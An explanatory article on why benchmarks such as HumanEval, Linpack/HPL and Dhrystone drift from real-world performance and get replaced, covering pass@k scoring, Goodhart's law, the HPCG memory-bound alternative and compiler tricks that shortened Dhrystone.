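# How capability benchmarks come to diverge from real-world performance and are replaced

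## What a benchmark is and how its score becomes a headline

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, that people use to compare systems. There are benchmarks for supercomputers, processors, translation programs and AI models. The score stands in for real-world performance, which is how well the system does the work its users want done and is harder to observe. The two diverge when the link between them weakens. For example, a processor may run the test programs faster without running users' own programs much faster, and an AI model may do well on exam questions that were in its training data. When the divergence becomes bad enough, people in the field build a new benchmark. Checking it and getting everyone to report scores on it takes longer than building it.

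### One task, from question to leaderboard

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, to test Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. They wrote the problems by hand because that code already contained solutions to many existing exercises.

One problem gives the model the first line of a function and an English description, which says the function should take a list of whole numbers and return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. The model has to write the rest of the function. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the correct result is 12, because programmers count positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2. Codex wrote a single line that adds up the numbers that meet both conditions.

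A grader then decides whether each answer is correct. The grader can be a person or another AI model. In HumanEval it is a set of unit tests, small checks that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the model's text with a reference solution, because programmers can write the same function in many ways.

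A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the task score is a share of attempts. The largest Codex model solved the odd-numbers problem about 17% of the time. It solved an easier one, adding 1 to every number in a list, 90% of the time, and a harder one, unscrambling a coded string, 0.5% of the time. To get such figures Chen and colleagues drew *n* = 200 answers per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and worked out the chance that at least one of *k* answers picked at random would pass:

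$$\operatorname{pass}@k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With *k* = 1, this is *c*/*n*. If 34 of the 200 answers are correct, the model scores 17% with one try and about 85% with ten. The score therefore depends on the rules for running the benchmark as well as on the questions.

The last step is to average the results over all 164 problems. With one try per problem, Codex solved 28.8%, an open model called GPT-J solved 11.4%, and GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, solved 0%. Ranking these scores makes a leaderboard. When Codex had a hundred tries per problem and got credit if any of them succeeded, it solved 70.2%.

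OpenAI put the HumanEval problems online, and other developers published their own scores. Two years later, *L2MAC* (2023) reported 90.2% for a system built around GPT-4 and took its rivals' scores from their own papers. In the same year, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to the same problems. Almost every model scored lower under this stricter grading than it had on the original tests, by up to 19.3% with one try per problem.

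### Why people accept a stand-in

HumanEval is a proxy, a measure used because the thing people care about is hard to measure directly. A company that wants to know whether a coding model will help its programmers could have half of them use it for several months and compare the results. But such a trial is expensive, no two projects are alike, and a newer model will probably be out before it ends. Testing a model's solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems with unit tests requires no human judge, and anyone can repeat the run or test another model on the same problems. Chen and colleagues also argued that unit tests are a suitable measure because programmers rely on them when deciding whether to accept new code.

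A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure, such as software engineering skill for a coding benchmark. A criterion is an outside measure of real-world performance used to check the benchmark, such as the share of a model's proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept. People often infer a model's ability from its score without looking at any criterion.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what that slide involves. A benchmark score is an average over the test items. It is a fair estimate of how the model would do on further items of the same kind, provided that the test data had no part in building the model, that the items are independent draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. Any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, which they write as

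$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M(F)* stands for the measured scores of a set of models, *A* for the assumptions and *I* for the conclusion. To get from HumanEval to software engineering skill, *A* would have to include the idea that a model good at writing short functions from a clear description is also good at finding a fault in a large program that somebody else wrote. That may be true. But the HumanEval score is no evidence for it, and researchers who study the validity of tests have several ways of looking for evidence elsewhere.

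### How one number takes over

argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, the summary of a talk by a machine-learning researcher, traces the pull towards a single number to reasonable demands. An evaluation that everyone involved can read and accept as fair has to be quantitative. One that covers many situations has to test many cases and report the average. After that, improving the system and raising the average become hard to tell apart.

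In 1966, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, two leading AI researchers gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers kept failing to deliver on such promises, and officials at DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of the work, had no good way to judge if anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s the agency settled on shared problems with public training data and a separate set of data for scoring. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods on a 1987 DARPA speech test, and that this result helped dry up funding for years. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph.

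Buyers like a single number because it is quick to read. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that many people use to compare AI models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter. A law firm that never asks a model about physics still gets a number in which science counts for a quarter. Artificial Analysis chose these equal weights, and different ones could change the order of the models.

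An index like this is a headline metric, the one benchmark number that buyers, builders and the press use to rank systems. Builders want one because it gives a large team something definite to improve. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) observes that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create benchmarks worth improving on. Investors also follow the results. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes that chief executives have recited their models' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. He also notes that an upset on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets around the world.

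### Ranking, level and trend

A headline number can support three claims: a ranking (this system is better than that one), a level (how good the system is in absolute terms), and a trend (how fast the field is improving). Each claim can be wrong independently of the others.

Suppose three systems come out a year apart and score 60, 64 and 68 on a benchmark. A company then gives each system 100 real jobs and counts how many it finishes acceptably. The table shows three possible results.

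| System | Benchmark score | Real jobs done: level fails | Real jobs done: ranking fails | Real jobs done: trend fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (year 1) | 60 | 30 | 60 | 64 |
| Birch (year 2) | 64 | 34 | 68 | 65 |
| Cedar (year 3) | 68 | 38 | 67 | 66 |

When a benchmark gets the level wrong, the order is right and so is the yearly gain of four points, but each system does only about half as well as its score suggests. When it gets the ranking wrong, every score is within four points of the truth and the gain from Ash to Cedar is nearly right (seven points against eight), but the leaderboard puts Cedar first when Birch is the better choice. When it gets the trend wrong, the order is right and the scores are within four points of the truth, but the benchmark shows a gain of four points a year when real performance is growing by one. A score that matched real work exactly for every system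 would get all three right. No benchmark comes close to that, so it matters whether someone is making a claim about level, ranking or trend.

Models' scores on a benchmark can change while their ranking stays nearly the same. The best-known evidence is from ImageNet. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* recounts how Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it in 2019 and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that do some of its grading. Scores rose slightly, and the rankings mostly stayed the same.

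Hardt concludes that machine-learning benchmarks have been useful to science mainly for their rankings, not their scores. But he doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as rankings were in the ImageNet years. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and a weaker model can outrank a stronger one if its training data included far more material resembling the test. In benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order at the top.

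The trend in AI progress can be uncertain even when nobody disputes how the models rank. METR, a research group in Berkeley, rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours. That was twice the estimate for the leading model two months before, and many people took it as a sign that progress was speeding up. But METR's margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. Although the new model was plainly better than the old ones, METR's estimates alone could not show whether the pace of progress had changed.

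Different people need benchmarks to support different claims. A researcher choosing between two training methods needs only a ranking. A hospital or a regulator needs to know how well a system performs, because even the best one available may not be good enough. Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) in which everyone who used benchmarks used them to compare models. Academics found that sufficient for following research progress, while people in product and policy jobs often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for real decisions. Koyejo thinks the trouble starts when people take a score made for one use and apply it to another without new evidence to support it.

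### Goodhart's law and what it leaves out

People usually cite Goodhart's law when a benchmark goes wrong. The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation chose whichever measure of the money supply had followed national income most steadily, and set targets for it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

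The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is catchier than Goodhart's original and broader, since it covers any measure, while Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships.

Neither version gives a reason. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, identify at least four mechanisms. Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky measurement error. A relationship that holds among ordinary scores may not hold among extreme ones. People who act on a measure can change it without changing what it stood for, as a teacher does by altering grades. And people with other aims can exploit the measure, as in the story, possibly a legend, that authorities in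 colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. A fix for one mechanism may not work for another. More careful measurement, for example, would reduce the effect of luck but would not stop people from breeding cobras.

The law also fits some of the facts badly. ImageNet was a target for nearly a decade of fierce competition, and its ranking of models survived. In other cases a benchmark loses touch with real work although nobody has put any pressure on it, because the work has moved on. To repair or replace a benchmark, people need to know which of several causes is operating:

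- The work changes while the test stays as it was, as happened with Linpack, the equation-solving benchmark that ranks supercomputers.
- Makers tune their products to the test's own tasks, and the gain does not carry over to other work.
- Picking the top scorer from a large field also picks out good luck and quirks of the scoring, so the winner tends to look better than it is.
- Test questions or answers leak into a model's training data, and the model can recall what it was supposed to work out.
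- Scores approach the ceiling, and the test can no longer separate the best systems from one another.
- The grader accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, a fault that came to light in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from repairs to real software.
- The test leaves out the setting in which people will use the system, including the colleagues, half-stated instructions and shifting goals that come with most jobs.

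## When the work changes but the test does not: Linpack and HPCG

Twice a year the TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. The task in this benchmark, called Linpack, has hardly changed since the list began in 1993. Over that time, supercomputers' arithmetic has sped up far more than their ability to fetch data from memory. Linpack needs a lot of arithmetic and little fetching, so its score can drift away from real-world performance without any cheating, leaked answers or bad grading.

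### From a users' guide to a world ranking

Linpack was originally a package of Fortran routines for solving linear equations. Its users wanted to know how long a problem would take on their own computers, so the developers put timings in an appendix to the users' guide. *Confessions of an Accidental Benchmarker*, a 2013 set of slides by Dongarra, Luszczek and Heroux, dates the first report to 1977, when it covered machines from the Cray 1 supercomputer to the DEC PDP-10. The title refers to Jack Dongarra, who helped to write Linpack and now helps to compile the TOP500. His benchmarking was accidental because the timings were meant to help people use the package, and he had not set out to rank computers.

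Dongarra, Heroux and colleagues (2016), in *HPC Benchmarking*, list the versions that followed. The first had 100 equations in 100 unknowns, because its 80 kilobytes of data fitted in every machine. Nobody was allowed to alter the code by hand. A 1986 version had 1,000 equations and allowed hand tuning, and from 1991 each site could choose the problem size that suited its machine. Supercomputer centres now run a program called High-Performance Linpack (HPL).

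Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier, who founded the TOP500, had been tracking the supercomputer market by counting installed machines. The counts meant little once machines differed enormously in size. Ranking by measured speed solved that problem, and HPL could measure speed on every machine.

To get an HPL score, a centre solves *n* equations, measures the time *t* in seconds, and divides a standard operation count by it:

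$$R \approx \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}n^3}{t}$$

In June 2016 the Chinese machine Sunway TaihuLight solved 12,288,000 equations in 3.7 hours. That takes about 1.24 × 10²¹ operations, so its speed was 93 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second). Because the operation count comes from a formula, a program that used a method with fewer steps would be credited with operations it never performed. The rules therefore require Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools, in full 64-bit arithmetic. They also disqualify any computer whose main purpose is a high place on the list.

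HPL was a reasonable guide at first. When Linpack began, arithmetic was slow compared with moving numbers. Dongarra and colleagues recall that in the early 1990s the HPL ranking correlated strongly with the ranking that full-scale applications would have given. A maker who designed for HPL also made users' programs faster. The slides give no figures for this correlation, so the claim rests on the memory of people closely involved.

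### Operations per byte

The reason the link weakened is a matter of simple arithmetic. HPL's system of equations is dense, which means that every equation involves every unknown. There are *n*² coefficients, and each takes up 8 bytes. The number of operations for each byte of data is

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}n^3}{8n^2} = \frac{n}{12}$$

With 100 equations that is about 8 operations per byte. With TaihuLight's 12 million equations it is about a million.

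No processor can hold a matrix of that size in its cache, the fast memory next to it, so it has to fetch parts of the matrix more than once. But HPL can work on small blocks that fit. Multiplying two blocks of *b* by *b* numbers takes 2*b*³ operations. Moving the two blocks in and the result out takes 24*b*² bytes, which again gives *b*/12 operations per byte. Blocks 240 numbers wide are enough for 20 operations per byte, and three of them need only 1.4 megabytes.

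Many scientific programs, unlike Linpack, do little arithmetic for each byte they read from memory. To simulate heat, airflow or weather, a program divides space into a grid and solves differential equations on it. The temperature at each point depends directly only on the points next to it, so the matrix of coefficients is sparse, meaning nearly all of them are zero. The program stores only the nonzero coefficients, at 8 bytes each, plus a 4-byte index recording which unknown each one belongs to. When it multiplies this matrix by a list of numbers, it uses each coefficient for one multiplication and one addition. That is 2 operations per 12 bytes, or one-sixth of an operation per byte, and a larger grid does not raise this ratio.

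A machine's peak speed is the rate at which it could do arithmetic if it never had to wait for data. If memory is the only thing that can hold it up, then

$$\text{share of peak} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{operations per byte in the program}}{\text{operations per byte the machine can do}}\right)$$

A machine that can do 10 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte can run HPL at full speed once the blocks are more than 120 numbers wide, because HPL then does more than 10 operations per byte. The sparse product does only one-sixth of an operation per byte, so it reaches one-sixth divided by 10, or 1.7% of peak. The table shows the effect of improving either the machine's arithmetic speed or its memory speed, with speeds in trillions per second.

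| Machine | Peak arithmetic | Bytes fetched | Speed on dense system | Speed on sparse product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Twice the arithmetic | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.17 |
| Twice the memory speed | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.33 |

HPL would rank the machine with twice the arithmetic speed first and the other two equally. But for someone who simulates airflow, the machine with faster memory is the better choice.

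A machine that could fetch six bytes from memory in the time it takes to do one arithmetic operation would run both dense and sparse jobs at full speed, so its HPL speed would match its sparse speed. HPL can still rank machines correctly when their memory is much slower than that, as long as they all have about the same balance between arithmetic and memory speed, because sparse speed is then the same small fraction of HPL speed on every machine. The ranking becomes wrong when some makers add far more arithmetic capacity than others, for example by attaching graphics chips.

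### The case against HPL in 2013

Michael Heroux and Jack Dongarra argued for a second benchmark in their 2013 paper *Toward a new metric for ranking high performance computing systems*. They wrote that HPL was becoming an unreliable measure of performance for a growing number of important scientific applications. In slides from the same year, Dongarra and colleagues said the correlation between HPL and application performance had weakened most for programs that solve differential equations.

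They were just as worried about HPL's effect on the design of new machines. A design that raises the HPL score can be wrong for the programs a centre runs, or can include components those programs hardly use. DEIXIS's *Multitalented Metric* describes the temptation to pack a machine with processors for a good rating without giving it the memory performance that other kinds of computation need. Dongarra and colleagues expected the gap to grow, and warned that a computer able to reach an exaflop (a thousand petaflops) on HPL might be very unattractive for real applications.

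The test also took longer to run as machines grew. A machine with four times the memory can hold twice as many equations, which take eight times as many operations to solve. If it is also four times as fast, the run still takes twice as long. Early leaders of the list finished in under an hour, but Sequoia, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, needed about 23 hours in 2012 and used about $8,600 worth of energy. A Japanese machine took 60.5 hours, and nobody could use it for science during that time.

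### What HPCG computes

The new benchmark was High Performance Conjugate Gradients, or HPCG. It solves a sparse system from a simple three-dimensional grid. The equation for each interior point has 27 nonzero coefficients, one for the point itself and 26 for its neighbours in the surrounding cube. The program starts with a guess and improves it in repeated rounds. In each round it does four kinds of work:

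- It multiplies the sparse matrix by a vector, which means streaming the whole matrix from memory.
- It adds up products of vectors across the entire machine, and every processor has to wait for the total.
- It updates several long vectors, with very little arithmetic for each number it moves.
- It runs a preconditioner, a rough solution that cuts the number of rounds needed. This sweeps through the grid and through three coarser copies of it, each with an eighth as many points. Within a sweep, many points have to wait for a neighbour's new value, which makes it hard to keep thousands of processors busy.

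Centres may rewrite the code for their own machine and store the matrix in a different format, but they have to report the time spent converting it. They must not exploit the grid's regularity, because grids in real applications are often irregular. The original plan was to repeat the calculation for at least five hours, clear the caches between repetitions, and report any difference between the answers, down to the last bit.

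The NAS suite, a set of tests from NASA, already included a conjugate gradient benchmark, but it made different demands on the machine than real programs that use the same algorithm. Dongarra and colleagues rejected it because it scattered its nonzero coefficients at random. In a real simulation, neighbouring points tend to lie close together in memory, so caches help much more than they do with a random matrix. The NAS test also lacked a preconditioner.

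By June 2016, 80 systems had HPCG results. Dongarra and colleagues list these as the first seven, with each machine's place on the two lists in brackets:

| Machine | HPL, petaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | 33.9 (2nd) | 0.580 (1st) | 1.1% |
| K computer | 10.5 (5th) | 0.554 (2nd) | 4.9% |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 93.0 (1st) | 0.371 (3rd) | 0.3% |
| Sequoia | 17.2 (4th) | 0.330 (4th) | 1.6% |
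| Titan | 17.6 (3rd) | 0.322 (5th) | 1.2% |
| Trinity | 8.1 (7th) | 0.183 (6th) | 1.6% |
| Mira | 8.6 (6th) | 0.167 (7th) | 1.7% |

Most of the shares of peak are close to the 1.7% in the worked example. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, combined ordinary processors with Nvidia graphics chips and led the TOP500 in November 2012. It was 67% faster on HPL than Japan's K computer, which used only ordinary processors, but the K computer was 72% faster on HPCG.

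Trinity, a Cray machine at Los Alamos, moved up only one place, past Mira. The same seven machines fill the first seven places on both lists, and for the ten HPCG leaders the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. HPL was therefore still useful for distinguishing very large machines from large ones, but it was a much worse guide for choosing between two machines near the top, as a buyer with a fixed budget is likely to have to do.

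The trend looks worse than the ranking. The K computer led the TOP500 in 2011. By June 2016 the HPL record was nine times as high, but the best HPCG score was only 5% above the K computer's.

### Testing the scores against run times

All of this compares one benchmark with another. HPCG uses memory much as many scientific programs do, which is a reason to expect it to predict their speed, but that prediction still has to be tested. In 2013 Dongarra and colleagues put validation against real applications on real machines first among their next steps. Their 2016 update contains little such validation. It reports that a student competition had replaced HPL with HPCG the year before, and that the HPCG order matched the overall ranking of the students' machines.

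The better evidence on HPL is older than HPCG. McCalpin (2003), in *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC*, took 939 published results from a suite of scientific programs and looked for hardware figures that would predict them. He assumed that a program first does its arithmetic and then waits for memory, so the two times add up:

$$\text{time per operation} = \frac{1}{\text{peak speed}} + \frac{x}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

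Here *x* is the number of bytes that each operation needs from main memory. McCalpin reduced it from 0.80 for machines with small caches to 0.16 for machines with large ones. The model matched the results with a typical error of 16%. This figure makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because he chose the constants to fit these same results and worked out memory bandwidth from the run time of one program in the suite.

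McCalpin also explained why the times have to be added. If a composite score simply averages speeds, faster arithmetic always raises it, even for a program that spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. When times are added, each further gain in arithmetic speed helps less. To show how this could change a ranking, he compared two IBM machines using made-up but plausible values. For a program whose processors exchange long messages, the first machine scored 45 billion useful operations a second and the second scored 23 billion. With short messages, the scores were 13 billion and 21 billion, so the second machine ranked higher.

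*How Well Can Simple Metrics Represent the Performance of HPC Applications?* (Carrington, Laurenzano and colleagues, 2005) tested how well simple metrics predicted the run times of real applications on a range of supercomputers. No single simple metric predicted them adequately, and a weighted sum of several metrics also did poorly, even with the best possible weights. A better method traced each application, counted the different kinds of operations it performed, and combined those counts with the machine's measured speed at each kind. Its predictions were 80% accurate on average.

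A larger study followed from some of the same researchers. Dongarra, Graybill and colleagues (2008), in *DARPA's HPCS Program*, describe its starting point as a sum of three times:

$$\text{run time} \approx \frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{arithmetic rate}} + \frac{\text{memory operations}}{\text{memory rate}} + \frac{\text{communication}}{\text{transfer rate}}$$

HPL measures only the arithmetic rate. According to the chapter, arithmetic tends to take little time compared with memory access in large parallel applications.

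The researchers ran five applications, including an ocean model, a weather model and a code for airflow around aircraft, on 20 US military systems. They ran each with two inputs and three processor counts, which gave about 600 run times, typically of an hour or two. They then fitted those times using either 10 or 18 measurements of each machine's memory and network. The measurements did not include arithmetic speed, although they did include the speed of the innermost cache, which tends to rise with processor speed. The fit was still within about 10 to 15% on average, but the error was 51% on one Cray machine.

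Fitting known run times is easier than predicting new ones. When the researchers left out one machine and predicted its run times from the others, the error was usually under 10% if the others included machines of similar design. For an SGI Altix, which had no close match in the data, the predictions were rarely within 20%. Detailed tracing did better, with an average error of 8% over 270 predictions on nine machines, but experts had to adjust the method for each kind of machine. Simple measurements therefore work worst for buyers considering an unusual new design, who most need a prediction.

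None of these studies could include HPCG. Radulovic, Asifuzzaman and colleagues, in *HPC Benchmarking*, later ran it beside HPL and seven production applications on MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer in Barcelona. They measured how much of the machine's attainable arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth each program used. These are the averages for the smallest number of processors they tried with each program:

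| Program | Field | Arithmetic speed used | Memory bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | benchmark | 81% | 26% |
| CP2K | chemistry | 51% | 38% |
| Quantum Espresso | chemistry | 24% | 74% |
| BQCD | particle physics | 17% | 82% |
| GENE | plasma physics | 10% | 63% |
| NEMO | ocean modelling | 4% | 86% |
| GADGET | astronomy | 3% | 37% |
| ALYA | mechanics | 2% | 47% |
| HPCG | benchmark | 0.1% | 98% |

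All seven applications lie between the two benchmarks on both measures. This agrees with Dongarra and colleagues, who report that some people see HPL and HPCG as bookends and that application teams know where their own programs fall between them. Six of the seven are closer to HPCG in their use of arithmetic. On the memory measure, four are closer to HPCG and three to HPL.

GADGET puts heavy demands on neither resource, so neither benchmark captures whatever limits its speed. Average bandwidth use can also hide how often memory slows a program down. ALYA uses 47% of the memory bandwidth on average, but it spends 55% of its computing time above 80%, where requests pile up and memory becomes a serious bottleneck. CP2K's average is not much lower, yet it spends only about 4% of its computing time above 80%. As Radulovic and colleagues added processors, communication between the processors took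 up a growing share of the run and eventually became the largest part. They used only one supercomputer, so their results cannot show whether HPCG ranks different machines correctly.

Together, the studies give good reason to doubt that HPL predicts run time well. They are much weaker evidence that it once did and then stopped, because single metrics were already poor predictors by 2005 and none of the studies follows the same applications across machines from the early 1990s onwards. The claim that the correlation was lost rests mainly on the change in hardware, which is well understood, and on the judgement of people who ran the benchmark throughout. The claim that HPCG tracks applications better also rests more on its design than on measured run times.

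### Two rankings, then three

Dongarra and colleagues proposed HPCG as an alternative ranking of the same machines, just as the Green500 already ranked them by energy efficiency. Heroux and Dongarra never asked the TOP500 to drop HPL. HPL is easy to run, its answers are easy to check, and outsiders find it easy to understand. It also puts a new machine under heavy stress, which helps to expose faults, and has decades of comparable results.

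They also made a narrower defence of HPL, that a computer that does badly on Linpack will probably disappoint its owner on real applications too. HPL is therefore useful for spotting a bad machine. But a high score does not show that a machine is good for a particular job, as buyers were assuming when they based a purchase on one number.

An earlier alternative, the HPC Challenge, was announced in 2003 and combined HPL with tests of memory and communication. But it defined no overall score, as McCalpin pointed out at the time, so it offered no single number to replace HPL's. HPCG does give a single number, and its entries rose from 15 in June 2014 to 80 two years later, which was still less than a fifth of the TOP500 list.

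The newest TOP500 list came out on November 16, 2026. TOP500 (2026) reports that LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, leads on both HPL and HPCG, and that the first ten places on the main list have not changed since June. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives the HPL scores of the other leaders, and Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) gives El Capitan's current HPCG score. The HPCG scores below for Frontier and Aurora are June figures from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

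A third benchmark, HPL-MxP, solves a dense system like HPL's but lets the machine do most of the calculation with shorter, less precise numbers and then refine the answer. HPL's rules forbid this. Chips designed for AI are much faster with short numbers, so HPL-MxP measures a strength that HPL does not. Its scores in the table also date from June and come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*.

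| System | HPL, exaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPCG as share of HPL | HPL-MxP, exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 22.00 | 1.0% | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 17.41 | 1.0% | 16.7 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 14.05 | 1.0% | 11.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 5.61 | 0.6% | 11.6 |

These four rank in the same order on HPL and HPCG. On HPL-MxP, LineShine comes last, with less than half of El Capitan's score, because it relies on general-purpose processors and has no accelerator chips. The fifth exascale machine, Germany's JUPITER Booster, had no submitted HPCG result as of June. The HPL and HPCG rankings differ most clearly on Japan's Fugaku. It falls short of an exaflop on HPL, but it ranked third on HPCG in June with 16.00 petaflops, ahead of Frontier and nearly three times as fast as Aurora.

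The gap between HPL and HPCG scores has not grown steadily, although Dongarra and colleagues expected it to grow. Since June 2016, the best HPL score has risen 24-fold and the best HPCG score 38-fold. But TaihuLight, the HPL leader in 2016, had unusually slow memory. Tianhe-2, the leader before it, reached 1.7% of its HPL speed on HPCG, compared with 1.0% for LineShine. The gap has therefore narrowed if measured from TaihuLight, but widened if measured from Tianhe-2.

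Much of the world's new computing hardware never appears on the TOP500 list. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* describes the list as the machines that "happened to submit" results. Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest since it began, which Tom's Hardware attributes to AI data centres taking so much of the hardware supply. The combined HPL speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months. In 1993 the list was a way to follow the market for very fast computers, but its combined speed now leaves out most of that market's growth.

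## When products are tuned to the test: Dhrystone and the SPEC suites

HPL became less representative of many users' programs because hardware changed. Processor benchmarks of the 1980s had a different problem. Makers found ways to shorten the test itself, mostly through the compiler, which translates source code into a processor's instructions. Most processor benchmarks come as source code, so a score measures the processor and the compiler together, and a better translation can raise it with no change to the chip.

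### From instruction counts to Dhrystone

Makers used to quote a processor's speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. *Dhrystone Benchmark* (Weicker, 1988) points out that MIPS figures are not comparable between processors with different instruction sets, because some processors need several simple instructions for a step that others do in one. If a job takes ten million simple instructions on one machine and four million complex ones on another, and both finish in a second, the machines are equally fast but rate 10 and 4 MIPS. Instruction times also vary widely within one maker's range. *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?* (Henning, 2021) describes a minicomputer maker's 1985 table of instruction times that runs from 0.096 (presumably microseconds) to 9,007.

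Reinhold Weicker, who worked at Siemens, had published an alternative called Dhrystone in 1984. He started from statistics on how often programs use each feature of a programming language, and wrote a short program that uses those features in the same proportions. In the C version, one pass executes 103 statements. About half of them assign a value to a variable, a third control the program's flow through loops and if-tests, and a sixth call a procedure, a named piece of code that a program can run from several places. The program computes nothing useful. A computer's score is the number of passes it completes per second.

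People soon turned this score back into MIPS. Barber's *The Trouble with Benchmarks, Revisited*, a 1992 column in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, traces the practice to about 1985, when a group at Intergraph measured 1,757 passes per second on a VAX 11/780 minicomputer. The industry regarded that VAX as a 1 MIPS machine, so makers calculated

$$\text{Dhrystone MIPS} = \frac{\text{passes per second}}{1757}$$

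A processor can score more MIPS by this formula than it can physically execute, because a good compiler uses far fewer instructions for each pass than the VAX's compiler did.

### How compilers shortened the test

Weicker's proportions mattered only if the processor carried out all the statements. But compilers are designed to remove unnecessary work, which is nearly all of the work in Dhrystone.

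The simplest way for a compiler to speed up a program is to delete calculations whose results the program never uses. *Synthetic Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, reports that optimizing compilers could easily discard 25% of the Dhrystone code, including the instructions for managing loops that run only once.

Compilers also used inlining, which replaces a procedure call with a copy of the procedure's code. This saves the instructions for passing values, jumping to the procedure and returning. It also lets the compiler analyze more of the program at once, which helped a lot with Dhrystone because the program reads no input. At one point Dhrystone sets one variable to 2 and another to 3, then repeats a loop while the first is smaller. The loop adds 1 to the first variable, so a compiler can work out that the loop runs once and leave out the test. Inside the loop the program calculates 5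 × 2 − 3, which the compiler can replace with 7.

Barber, whose company sold compilers, counted the instructions that one machine executed per pass of Dhrystone 1.1 as he turned on more of these optimizations:

| Compiler setting | Instructions per pass |
|---|---|
| Local optimization only | 680 |
| Variables kept in registers, the processor's fastest storage | 461 |
| Standard optimization across whole procedures | 407 |
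| Inlining and full optimization | 297 |

If every instruction takes the same amount of time, the score is 2.3 times as high with the last setting as with the first. A compiler that did every possible calculation in advance would leave no instructions to execute.

A third saving came from copying strings. A C string ends with a zero byte, and the standard copying routine is not given its length, so it has to check every byte for the zero. Dhrystone copies a 30-character string that is written into the program, so a compiler can use the known length to move the string and its zero byte as eight four-byte words, without checking any bytes. According to *Synthetic Benchmarks*, one C compiler had an option that did this and also assumed that the strings started at word boundaries in memory. The option raised the overall Dhrystone score by 20 to 30%, although an estimated 99.70 to 99.98% of typical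 string copies could not have used it.

The gain was so large because Dhrystone spends much of its time on strings. Weicker measured the share at 23% on a VAX 11/785, and the maker of the R3000 processor reported 34%. Weicker conceded that Dhrystone's strings are longer than average. Its string comparison finds no difference until the twentieth character, later than most comparisons in real programs do.

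### Why Version 2 only partly worked

In 1988 Weicker published a second version of Dhrystone that was harder for compilers to shorten. It prints the main program's variables at the end, so the compiler cannot treat them as unused. He added statements to branches the program never takes, because a compiler that cannot rule out those branches has to keep the variables they mention. He also rearranged some arithmetic in which a division had cancelled out a multiplication.

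Dhrystone's rules required testers to compile its two source files separately, so that the compiler could not use the code in one file to optimize the other. They banned inlining Dhrystone's own procedures, because the share of procedure calls was part of the benchmark's design. Testers could use most other optimizations if they reported them.

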